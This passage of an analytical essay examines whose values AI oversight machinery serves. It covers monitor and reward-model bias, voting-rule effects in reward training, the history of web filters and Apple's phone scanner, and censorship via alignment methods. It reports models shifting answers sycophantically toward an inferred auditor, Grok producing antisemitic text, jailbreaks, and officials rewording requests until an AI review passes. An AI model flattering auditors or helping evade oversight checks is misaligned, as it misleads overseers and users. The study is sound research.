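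Even a representative team did not protect everyone equally. Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%, under all four realistic teams that Chen and Lee tried. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users caught up with other users only when they made up more than about 40% of the team, far above their share of the population. These patterns also held under several other ways of combining the moderators' judgments.

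The simulation shows that the choice of labellers can change who benefits, even if the software and the written rules stay the same. But its measure of success counts each toxic comment removed as a gain and subtracts nothing for the loss of comments that people wanted to read. Someone who cares most about free speech might prefer the team that removed least, so "protection" is a mixed term too.

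### Monitors and AI judges

Companies increasingly use AI models in place of human labellers, so it matters how well these models reflect people's judgments. Li and colleagues tested this with the same 150 requests. They gave 100 of the requests to the systems that could learn from them, then compared every system's ratings of the other 50 with people's ratings.

| System | What it learned from | Average error, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
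|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Nothing | 39 |
| WildGuard, a specialised monitor, giving yes-or-no answers | No ratings from the study | 40 |
| WildGuard, giving probabilities | No ratings from the study | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 | No ratings from the study | 26 |
| GPT-4.1 | The average person's ratings | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 | The individual's own ratings | 20 |

WildGuard did no better than chance when it was limited to yes-or-no answers. This test is partly unfair, because a yes-or-no answer will always be far from a rating of 50, and the researchers had chosen difficult requests. Still, monitors like this one do make yes-or-no decisions. WildGuard did better when it gave probabilities, which supports Jeffrey's advice to report them.

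General-purpose models did much better than the specialised monitors. Li and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so newer ones may do better still. But a more capable model may not remove the limit shown in the last two rows of the table. GPT-4.1 hardly improved when it learned the average person's ratings, but improved considerably when it learned each individual's. If two people rate a request at 20 and 80, a single shared rating must be at least 30 points away from one of their ratings.

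AI judges also have their own gaps and biases. Claude Opus 4 declined to rate about 15% of the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 11%, which leaves gaps in the kind of material a monitor has to handle. A study cited in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4 leaned slightly left of human judges when it classified the political bias of news sources. A company that used such a model to check its chatbot for political balance would build a small error into the check.

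Some errors harm the people a monitor is meant to protect. Chen and Lee cite research in which both algorithms and users were especially likely to flag posts about personal experiences of racial discrimination as toxic. An algorithm could make this mistake because a post that reports an insult contains many of the same words as the insult. Supporters and opponents of strict moderation would presumably agree that such posts should not be flagged as toxic.

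### The political lean of reward models

A reward model's scores shape another model's behaviour, so any political lean in the scores may spread to that model. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues asked whether a reward model would lean politically even if it learned only to prefer true statements to false ones (*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, 2024).

Researchers trained reward models of three sizes on each of four datasets, which covered scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and very obvious truths. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human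 preferences also leaned left.

The leftward lean varied by topic. It was strong on labour unions, for example, but on taxes the models preferred right-leaning statements. This makes it hard to explain the result by saying that the left is right about the facts, since "taxes should be lower" is not a statement that facts alone can confirm.

Fulay and colleagues looked for simpler explanations of the lean. Before training, they removed the political material they found, which made up about 2% of one data set and less than 1% of the others. They also trained a simple model that could learn only from short sequences of words, to check whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared a style. Style seemed to explain the lean for the data set of obvious truths but not for the other three. They left the cause open. Another AI model had written the political statements, which may have affected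 the results.

Later work suggests one possible cause, which is that reward models inherit biases from the existing language models that developers train further to build them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

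Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original Llama and Gemma models, before any training on human preferences. The difference remained when they trained new reward models from both with identical data and settings. They did not measure left-right political leaning, so their study doesn't prove that Fulay's models inherited their politics. But it is direct evidence that a reward model's values don't come only from its training examples, so an engineer who chooses Llama because it runs faster also chooses a slightly different set of values.

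Other researchers have questioned the size of chatbots' political lean. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that recent studies confirm that chatbots lean left but find that earlier tests exaggerated the lean, and that small changes in a question's format can change the result. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all leaned left when the researchers gave no information about who was asking. When the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican, the answers moved sharply to the right. Shifts to the right were eight times as large as shifts to the left.

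One interpretation is that the models infer who is likely to be giving them a political questionnaire and adjust their answers to suit that person. An auditor who asks the questions in only one way may then be measuring this adjustment more than the model's political lean. This would not explain Fulay's results so easily, because those reward models were scoring statements rather than answering a questioner. A test of political lean therefore needs several kinds of questioner, just as a test of a monitor needs several kinds of user.

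### What would remain in a perfect monitor

Engineers can remove some of these biases without making anyone worse off, and people of any party could support that. Suppose one group has the 1.5% false-alarm rate because the monitor learned from very few of that group's messages. With more examples, engineers might lower the rate to 0.5% and still catch just as many harmful sessions. The group would then have 5,000 fewer false alarms.

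Some faults in reward models are of this kind too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several of them to training data in which the answers people chose were more often flattering or padded than the ones they rejected. The models learned this pattern and often relied on it too heavily. Engineers can measure and correct the imbalance, and hardly anyone has a political stake in whether answers are padded.

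Better engineering also makes the choice of threshold less important. For example, a much better monitor might have one setting that catches 99 of the 100 harmful sessions with 100 false alarms, and another that catches 96 with 10. People who disagree about privacy and crime would still disagree about which setting to use, but the choice would affect 3 harmful sessions and 90 harmless ones, instead of 30 and 9,000.

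A monitor that never made a mistake would leave no threshold to argue about, but somebody would still have to set the standard for what counts as a mistake. A perfect monitor for "help with evading law enforcement" would treat the phone question exactly as the people who defined the category wanted, whether that team was mostly male or mostly female.

Software that never raised a false alarm could still refuse demonstrators far more often than lobbyists. The company could narrow the category, apply different rules to different groups or accept the imbalance, but more accurate software would not help it choose among these options.

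## Whether pooling people's judgments favours some of them

A company that needs a standard for its monitor or chatbot usually asks many people, who disagree, and then has to combine their judgments into one. Voting theorists have known for more than two centuries that there are several ways to count people equally, and that these can produce different winners from the same votes. So a company that tries to be neutral by counting everyone equally still has to choose which of these methods to use.

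### Two options and majority rule

Voting theory defines equal treatment precisely. A voting rule is anonymous if the result stays the same when voters swap ballots. It is neutral if it treats the options alike, so that swapping two options' names on every ballot also swaps them in the result. Majority rule meets both conditions, but so does a useless rule that calls every vote a tie. Theorists therefore add a third condition, positive responsiveness, under which an option that is winning or tied must win outright if one more voter switches to it.

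May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets all three conditions. Holliday and Pacuit (2023) give a short proof in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*. Suppose 55 people prefer A and 45 prefer B, but B wins or ties under some rule. If ten of A's supporters switch to B, B leads by 55 votes to 45, and positive responsiveness makes B the only winner. But this is the original vote with the names A and B swapped, so A should now win or tie, which contradicts B being the only winner.

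The theorem doesn't extend to three options, where majority rule may fail to produce a winner. If one voter ranks the options X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and another Z, X, Y, then two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, point out that many other rules meet the three conditions once there are more than two options.

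One of these is the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last.

Theorists can narrow the choice of rule by adding more conditions, but different conditions lead to different rules. One condition Holliday and Pacuit add is that an option should not lose because an extra voter ranked it first. Their conditions lead to Minimax, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. They note that other sets of conditions lead to Borda and several other rules, and they leave open which set is best.

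### How a reward model counts votes

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two answers' scores *a* and *b* into a predicted share of people who choose the first answer, 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Training looks for the scores that make people's choices most likely by minimising the sum of −log P over all the choices, where P is the predicted share for the chosen answer. The formula assumes that everyone shares the same scores and applies them with some random error. It therefore treats a 55–45 split as a sign that everyone finds the two answers almost equally good, even if the split comes from two groups with firm and opposite views.

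*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data, such as who made each choice. It proves that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the central equation to much older work by Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament.

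The result follows from how the fit works. At the best scores, each answer's predicted wins against all its rivals add up to its actual wins. The predictions for single pairs can be wrong as long as these totals are right. An answer with more wins in total therefore gets a higher score, and an answer's total wins are its Borda count. (The exact result assumes that people compare every pair equally often, that the company has unlimited data, and that each answer can have any score.)

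Suppose a chatbot could respond to the question about phone tracking with full instructions (A), general advice about privacy (B) or a refusal (C). Of 100 annotators, 55 prefer A to B and B to C. The other 45 prefer B to C and C to A.

Full instructions beat each of the other answers by 55 to 45, so majority rule picks A. The Borda scores are:

- A: 2 × 55 = 110
- B: 55 + 2 × 45 = 145
- C: 45

Borda therefore picks general advice, and so does a reward model fitted to the same choices.

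| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 55% | 37% |
| A preferred to C | 55% | 73% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that only 37% of people will prefer A to B, although 55% did. But its total for A is correct, since the predicted percentages (37 and 73) and the actual ones (55 and 55) both add up to 110.

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more common. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised version, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the three answers start out equally likely, the chatbot will give general advice 55% of the time when β is 1, and more than 99% of the time when β is 10. With β at 10, it will almost never give the answer that most annotators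 preferred to each alternative.

### What equal counting leaves open

Majority rule and Borda both count each annotator once and treat the three answers alike, so both are anonymous and neutral in the formal sense. But protesters do better under majority rule, and people who worry about rioters do better under Borda. A formally neutral rule can therefore still favour one group, and choosing between the rules is political because it settles who gets what among people who disagree. An engineer can make this choice without noticing, by using the standard formula. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training objective a "hidden ballot box".

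A routine step in preparing the data can change which voting rule the model follows. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers reduce each comparison to the answer the majority chose, treating the disagreement as noise. A model fitted to these labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat. Full instructions (A) now win because they beat two rivals, while general advice beats one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a similar result, that training follows the majority when a single evaluator labels each comparison.

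The winner also depends on which answers are on the list. Without refusal, full instructions would have won under Borda by 55 to 45. Horan and colleagues note that every rule of Borda's type can change its winner when a losing option drops out. The losing option may even be a near-duplicate of another answer. If C were a clumsier paraphrase of the general advice instead of a refusal, all 100 annotators could still rank the answers as before, and B would win only because the chatbot had produced two versions of it.

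Chatbots produce many near-copies of this kind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but somebody still has to choose how to measure similarity.

Annotators can also gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If 36 of the 55 people who want full instructions pretend to prefer a refusal to general advice, B falls to 109 points and A wins with 110. An organised group could do this more easily than scattered individuals.

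Equal counting also ignores how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose reading about the grant leaves the 80% of students who don't need it 1 unit worse off each, and the 20% who do 20 units better off each. Mentioning it would leave students 3.2 units better off on average, but it would lose a vote by 80 to 20.

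May's theorem does not help the low-income students, because there are only two options here and majority rule, the only rule that meets all his conditions, hurts them. A cleverer formula cannot always solve the problem either, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone do not contain enough information to rank answers reliably by average benefit. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could hand control to the people with the most extreme ones.

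Real reward models may not even follow unanimous preferences. They have to score answers that nobody has rated, so they can't score every answer independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model that adds up weighted features of an answer can rank an answer above one that every annotator preferred to it.

### Choosing a rule in advance

One reply is that a rule can be fair if people adopt it before they know whom it will favour. Nobody designed the Bradley–Terry formula to frustrate protesters, and people who lose on one question may win on the next. This is a good defence of the formula's neutrality of aim and neutrality of treatment. It is weaker when people can predict whether a rule will favour them. A permanent 45% minority knows it could lose every vote under majority rule. Under Borda, a movement whose demands provoke strong support and strong opposition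 can expect to lose to blander alternatives.

People could also adopt a rule because they like the compromises it produces. In the phone example, Borda gives everyone their first or second choice, while majority rule gives 45 people their last choice. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compared four standard voting rules on how well they picked statements that could serve as common ground. Borda did best, and plurality, which counts only first choices, did worst. Borda's critics object that it favours answers nobody minds over answers that many people love. It is reasonable to prefer either kind of answer, but annotators can't debate the choice if the company never tells them which rule it uses.

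A defender of separation could move the voting rule into the specification, so that society chooses it and engineers only carry it out. This would be an improvement, and it is consistent with the claim that most methods are reusable. But the defender would be conceding that the voting rule, which engineers had been choosing as a technical matter, affects which values prevail.

### Methods that keep disagreement visible

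Researchers have proposed many alternatives to a single pooled score, though *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) observes that developers rarely use formal voting methods when they train on human feedback.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models and give each one a weight. The aim is for the weighted share of models that prefer one answer to another to match the share of annotators who do. Two models would reproduce the annotators' choices on the phone question exactly, which no single set of Bradley–Terry scores can do. One would rank the answers A, B, C and have a weight of 55%, and the other would rank them B, C, A and have a weight of 45%.

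The tests used four datasets, three of human judgments and one of scores from other AI models. Two to four reward models matched the splits in opinion better than any single model that always sided with one answer could, and the gains levelled off at about six models. The method works without information about who the annotators are, so nobody has to decide in advance which groups count as the sides. Having to make that decision is a difficulty for Stray's survey of approval.

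A company could use these reward models to train several versions of its chatbot. It could show people several answers, let each user choose a version, or pick a version at random according to the weights. Random choice would give full instructions to 55% of the people who ask the phone question and general advice to the rest. This is proportional, but it treats people with the same question differently, and anyone could keep asking until they got the instructions. Halpern and colleagues think that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer on highly contested subjects.

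A company can also provably drop the most extreme reward models without losing much accuracy. This would reassure people who don't want a chatbot to represent every fringe view, but somebody has to decide which models are too extreme.

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one reward model but have it give each answer a range of scores. A wide range is a sign that people disagree. They tried this on a dataset in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. On "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Ranking answers by the bottom of their range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This caution gives extra weight to whoever objects most strongly, which is more appropriate for a question about nerve gas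 than for one about protest.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes replacing Borda with maximal lotteries. This rule gives each possible answer a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat it, on average, in majority comparisons. It always picks full instructions in the phone example, and it chooses at random among several answers when majority preferences form a cycle. Such cycles may be common, since *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a proof that they become almost certain as the number of annotators grows, if preferences can take any form. Halpern and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that, with one comparison from each annotator, maximal lotteries also keep the worst-case loss of average benefit close to the smallest possible.

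In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their choices between chatbot answers, then calculated how well different training methods would serve each person. Under ordinary pooled training, some people would do worse than if the model chose between answers at random. The same was true of a method that maximised average benefit, and of one that imitated a randomly chosen annotator, which gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences.

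They could prevent this by setting a minimum benefit for each person. But raising that minimum reduced the average benefit, mostly because accommodating a small number of people's preferences left everyone else worse off. These results depend on a simplified model that describes each person's preferences with 15 features, so the exact trade-off could differ in a real chatbot.

Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that a floor gives power to whoever sets it. But they argue that the choice of annotators in ordinary training already decides how much each person counts, and that their method at least makes the consequences explicit enough to contest. This is a good reason to publish the floor, but not to let the engineers choose it.

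### Written rules instead of votes

Developers can also rely less on pooled votes by training a model on a written specification, as in constitutional AI. If the specification allows the chatbot to explain how to stop phone tracking, the grader can apply that rule whether 55 or 45 annotators agree with it. The public can also read and dispute a written rule much more easily than a training formula.

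People still have to agree on the sentence. Halpern and colleagues note that writing a constitution also involves combining people's preferences about principles, and that somebody has to resolve conflicts between those principles. If 100 drafters had the same preferences as the 100 annotators, majority rule and Borda would produce different sentences. Researchers on the collective constitutional AI project drew up principles from public input, but *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* points out that their process offers no formal guarantees. A text has the practical advantage that people can vote on a few dozen principles instead of many thousands of answers, so they have time to argue about the voting rule as well.

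Some rules might not need a vote. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) calls for a fixed minimum set of objectives that pooled preferences cannot override, and accepts that this would exclude many preferences people hold. A ban on helping to make nerve gas is a good candidate for this set, because it would probably win under any of these voting rules. The phone question is a poor candidate, because fixing its answer in advance would overrule either the 55 or the 45.

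## What happens when the same machinery is given different rules

However people choose the rules for an oversight system, someone else may later replace them. Supporters of the separation view cite this retargeting as evidence that the machinery is neutral, because it will enforce anybody's rules, while critics cite it as evidence that the machinery serves whoever controls it. Engineers and lawyers had much the same argument about web filters in the 1990s and about phones in 2021.

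### Labels and filters on the web

In 1995, several governments proposed laws against distributing certain kinds of material online, often to protect children. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, developed the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS) as an alternative. It would let people block material as it arrived, without stopping anyone from publishing it. In *PICS*, Resnick and Miller (1996) presented the system as "Internet access controls without censorship".

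A rating service first chose what to measure. RSACi, an early service, rated pages for language, nudity, sex and violence. A label recorded the scores, such as 3 for language, 2 for sex and 0 for violence. Publishers could label their own pages, or an outside group could label pages it did not control. The Simon Wiesenthal Center, for example, could label neo-Nazi sites without the neo-Nazis' cooperation. Filtering software then compared each label with limits a parent had set. The parent might allow a 15-year-old a higher violence score than an eight-year-old. The parent also had to decide whether to block pages with no label.

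W3C standardised the format of the labels and how they were sent, but not the categories. Resnick and Miller compared this to specifying where on a package a label should go, and in what font, without specifying its wording. They called PICS "values-neutral" because it could accommodate any categories and criteria. This claim of content indifference was fair, since a church and an atheist society could write different labels that the same software could read.

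The law professor Lawrence Lessig accepted that PICS was neutral but still objected to it. In *Tyranny in the Infrastructure*, Lessig (1997) wrote that PICS supported the Nazi Party as much as the Jewish Defense League, and called it "the devil". He worried about where people could run the filter. A parent could run it on a child's computer, but an employer could also run it on an office network, an internet provider for all its customers, and a government for a whole country.

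A year later, Lessig (1998), in *What Things Regulate Speech*, described PICS as "horizontally" neutral between viewpoints and "vertically" neutral about who imposed the filter. He thought vertical neutrality was a fault, because free speech principles favour a reader's control over a government's. Readers might not even know about a filter higher up the network. A search engine, for instance, could silently leave blocked pages out of its results. Lessig cites the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg's report that the designers considered having the system tell users about such filtering, but rejected the idea.

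Lessig preferred a law that would make websites check visitors' ages before showing them material that is obscene for children. He argued that if a government may restrict one kind of speech but not others, it should promote a design that can restrict only that kind. An age check on pornography sites doesn't help a government block criticism of its parliament. But a government could retarget this design too, because the digital certificates Lessig had in mind could prove that a visitor was over 17 or a US citizen. It could use them to control who reads a page instead of what the page may contain.

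### The designers' reply and the fate of PICS

Resnick answered the critics in a list of questions and answers that he last revised in 1999. He divided filtering into six jobs:

1. Choosing the categories
2. Assigning the labels
3. Distributing the labels
4. Writing the filtering software
5. Deciding what to block
6. Running the software

Resnick writes in *PICS, Censorship, & Intellectual Freedom FAQ* that PICS let different people do each of these jobs and did none of them itself. A government could block a list of forbidden addresses without PICS. Parents and schools gained more from the standard, because they needed to combine one organisation's labels with another's software. Resnick therefore expected some local control to replace central control, though he did not know how much.

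He also conceded that PICS made it easier for a government to force publishers to label their own pages, because it supplied a format that filters could read. Without PICS, he said, governments would have found it difficult to impose compulsory filtering based on private organisations' labels. Asked whether there would be more control overall, he said yes, since people consume more of something when its price falls.

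Lessig's argument about governments also depended on cost. He expected competing companies to rate the web, and thought that converting one company's ratings into another scheme would cost far less than starting again. A determined censor such as China would filter anyway, but other governments might begin only once someone else had rated the web. Taiwan, for example, was exploring a state-sponsored PICS filter for all its internet providers, and he thought it would not have bothered if it had needed to rate the web itself.

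W3C could have tried to forbid some uses through a licence. Resnick explained that this would have undercut the technology's neutrality and made W3C decide who deserved to use it, which it was not competent to do. (In 2000, by contrast, the engineers who write the internet's protocols refused to standardise wiretapping.) W3C later proposed PICSRules, a common language for writing blocking rules. A coalition of anti-censorship groups urged W3C to reject it, fearing that repressive governments would use it, according to Computerworld's *Anti-censorship group Asks W3C to reject PICS addition*.

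Lessig and Resnick later came closer to agreeing. By 1998 Lessig admitted that his first reaction had been too strong and that labels had valuable uses, such as warning people about sites that collect personal information. In a joint paper, the two wrote that the effects to weigh when choosing a design include the other kinds of regulation it might make possible.

Neither man's prediction was properly tested, because hardly anyone labelled their pages. Microsoft included RSACi in Internet Explorer versions 3 to 6. Yet Phil Archer, who worked for more than eight years at RSACi's successor, the Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA), doubts in *ICRAfail* (2009) that the number of sites with ICRA labels ever reached 10,000. Most of the companies on ICRA's own board never labelled theirs. Parents therefore had to choose between blocking most of the web and allowing unlabelled pages, which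 left hardly any protection. Child welfare groups and film classifiers were supposed to offer ready-made settings, but they feared being blamed for every page the filter got wrong.

ICRA's label format could work with any vocabulary, but none could suit every set of values. ICRA had promised a "neutral and objective" vocabulary, with yes-or-no entries for things like gambling and bare breasts. Critics pointed out that including an entry for the promotion of weapons marked weapons as a concern, while leaving it out would also have been a judgment. ICRA dropped the words "neutral" and "objective" from its publicity.

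W3C replaced PICS with a newer standard, POWDER, in November 2009, and advised against developing any more software for PICS in *PICS Superseded by POWDER* (2009). POWDER is also little known. Archer's *Why simple content labelling is guaranteed to fail* explains that modern filters use lists of web addresses and analyse pages as they load. This supports Resnick's claim that censors did not need PICS. It is weaker evidence against Lessig, because his prediction depended on a market in cheap labels that never developed.

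Lessig noted that the best machines of his time could not distinguish an obscene story from a sex education textbook, and that this inability protected free speech. An AI monitor can usually tell them apart without the publisher's help or a staff of raters, which makes labeling cheap. Its operator can also describe a new category in a sentence and have software label millions of messages that same day.

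### Apple's plan to scan phones

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check their owners' photos for known images of child sexual abuse. Before uploading a photo to Apple's iCloud storage, the phone would turn it into a hash, a short number that stays the same when somebody resizes or slightly edits the picture. It would compare the hash with a list based on images that child protection organisations had collected. Once an account had about 30 matches, Apple could open copies of the matching pictures. An employee would check them, and Apple would report the user.

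Critics of Apple's scanner mostly shared the company's wish to stop child abuse. In *Bugs in Our Pockets*, fourteen computer security researchers objected that anyone who changed the list of hashes would change what the phone looked for, and that governments would press for additions (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021). Because a hash conceals the image it represents, an iPhone's owner could not have told an entry for an abuse image from one for a protest poster.

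Apple replied that it would refuse any government's demand to add other kinds of picture, and that it planned to use only hashes that at least two organisations under different governments had each supplied. The promise depended on Apple being willing to defy a government, which can harm a company, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon. The rule about two organisations offered more protection, because one government could not have added a poster by pressuring a single organisation. Apple's reviewers might also have noticed that the matches were posters. But a government with enough power over Apple could have ordered it to drop both safeguards and keep the scanner.

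Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. The following year it told a child safety group that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance, much as its critics had argued. The scanner would probably have caught some people who share images of abuse, so someone who trusts every future government not to misuse it could reasonably regret Apple's decision.

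PICS at least let parents choose their own labels. Apple's plan applied a single list to all users, and almost no one could read it. A chatbot company's list of forbidden categories is easier to publish than a list of hashes, but users have no more control over it than over Apple's list.

### Alignment methods in a censor's hands

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, apply a similar argument to AI alignment. They point out that methods for stopping a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre or criticising a president. They call these methods "purpose-agnostic" and say that governments and companies are already misusing them. They consider three stages at which somebody can control what a model says.

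| Stage | What the controller changes | What it takes | How deep the change goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | What the model learns in the first place | The whole training operation and a very large computing budget | Fundamental, since the model cannot repeat facts it never met |
| Further training | Which answers the model prefers or refuses | Access to the model's internal numbers and a moderate to large budget | Lasting, but other people can train it away or find tricks to get round it |
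| Control during use | Hidden instructions, and monitors that block messages | Access to the running system and often very little money | Shallow, but quick to make and to reverse |

Each stage can be used for widely accepted purposes or for contentious ones. A company can remove pornography from its training data by counting "dirty words", or remove political history by counting the names of dissidents. Ball and Hackemann cite a Financial Times report that Chinese companies begin by filtering out problematic information and compiling forbidden keywords. They also cite studies in which Western models censored themselves when people wrote to them in Simplified Chinese. One government's rules had spread to these models without their developers asking for it, because the models had learned from Chinese text that the government had already censored.

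Ball and Hackemann think that written rules make misuse easier when a model is trained further. A censor who relies on people's choices between answers has to recruit sympathetic annotators, collect new choices and train another reward model. With constitutional AI or deliberative alignment, the censor can edit the rules and run the same process again. These methods are the best example of separating rules from machinery because the rules can be changed without changing the process, which also makes the methods easy to retarget.

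Control during use can be even quicker. Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer that criticised Xi Jinping, then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught the finished text. In the United States, Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with, and the model's tone soon shifted, apparently because of changes to its hidden instructions. Such instructions are easy to add, but they may also change the model in unintended ways. After an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok produced antisemitic answers and praised Hitler.

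Ball and Hackemann accept that societies draw the line between free speech and hate speech in different places, so they do not treat every new rule as misuse. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of billions of users who cannot see or challenge it. This definition is not neutral, because a government that rejects free expression would reject the definition too. It covers the clearest cases but leaves others, such as the US procurement order, open to dispute.

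Ball and Hackemann consider two opposite objections. A libertarian might say that alignment research should stop, since nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for dangerous content. On this view, jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the software people use to get round national firewalls. Ball and Hackemann disagree because unaligned models can help criminals and have been linked to suicides, and because mistakes will matter more as AI systems act on their own.

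Others might think the danger is exaggerated, because a government can simply ban foreign models, as China has, and courts in liberal democracies can stop officials from abusing AI. Ball and Hackemann reply that legal protection depends on a state that is willing and able to enforce it. They add that the US constitution would probably stop the government from ordering censorship but might protect a company that slants its own model.

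The point about bans raises the question Resnick asked about PICS, which is whether the censor could have managed without the technology. Ball and Hackemann's cases show governments and companies using alignment methods for political ends, but they don't measure how much more effective the methods made the censorship. A ban or a keyword filter is crude. If officials block every message containing a minister's name, they also block students, journalists and the minister's admirers. A well-trained model could answer all of those people and refuse only the critics, or give the critics a softened version of events. Better alignment would then spare the censor most of the side effects. This is plausible, but showing how large the difference is would require comparing the two kinds of censorship.

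Ball and Hackemann want competition between models and outside tests for suppressed information that work without the developer's cooperation. Competition helps only people who can use a competing model, and a government can block their access. A test that counts how often a model refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre can help an auditor detect suppression, but a censor can use the same test to check that the model refuses often enough.

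### China's tests for generative AI

China has turned tests of this kind into official requirements. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and prohibit, among other things, incitement to overthrow the socialist system. In February 2024, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published test methods in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. The document lists 31 risks, including subversion of state power and separatism, but also terrorism, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy.

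A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to prepare three sets of questions and test the model on random samples from them.

| Set of questions | Smallest allowed set | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of the answers are acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
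| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

TC260 limits both missed harms and false alarms. Out of a sample of 300 questions it should refuse, a model may answer at most 15, and out of 300 it should answer, it may refuse at most 15. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a model cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether and has to tell permitted political questions from forbidden ones.

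Companies may prepare far more questions than the minimum. Ball and Hackemann cite reporting that the Chinese internet regulator requires 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 that models must decline to answer. About half of the questions models must decline concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

An American safety tester would recognise nearly all of this procedure. Developers elsewhere also measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, and use harmless ones to check that it does not refuse too much. The question about phone tracking could appear in either country's tests, and the same software would count the refusals. Chinese testers would probably put the question with those to refuse, while a civil liberties group in the United States would put it with those to answer.

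Chinese companies have released many chatbots under this system, which suggests that engineers can use the usual methods to teach a model a one-party state's rules well enough to satisfy its officials. The methods may not work equally well for every set of rules. Passing the tests also does not show how much work a company needed to do, how much worse the model became in other respects, or how easily users can get around the refusals.

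### A government that keeps the rules

Each of these censors needs to change a rule, a list or a label. A government could also misuse oversight machinery without changing its rules. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models this danger mathematically in governments that use AI for administrative decisions. Officials need to defend such decisions in court, so they surround the AI with standard criteria, thresholds and records.

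The model has three stages. First, legislators and institutions build safeguards, such as independent staff and quick appeals. Then a government under pressure to save money chooses how many decisions to send through AI-assisted review and how far to standardise it. Finally, a new government takes over, and with some probability its leader wants to weaken the limits on executive power.

Peterson divides official actions into clearly permissible, clearly impermissible and contested ones. The review marks every action Pass or Flag. Peterson calls the boundary between the two results the "alignment surface", using "alignment" to mean agreement with law and procedure rather than in its AI safety sense.

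Suppose the new leader wants a business regulator to harass companies that fund the opposition. In an ordinary agency, the leader would have to persuade many officials to read the rules selectively, and some might refuse or talk to a journalist. If AI does the reviewing, the leader's staff can submit a justification for inspecting those companies and, if it gets a Flag, change the wording or the order of steps and try again. They never have to break a rule openly, and they can reuse any justification that passes.

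The arithmetic favours persistence. Let *q* be the chance that one attempt passes, does real damage and survives long enough to matter. If the leader can make *M* attempts at each of *N* decision points, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*MN*).

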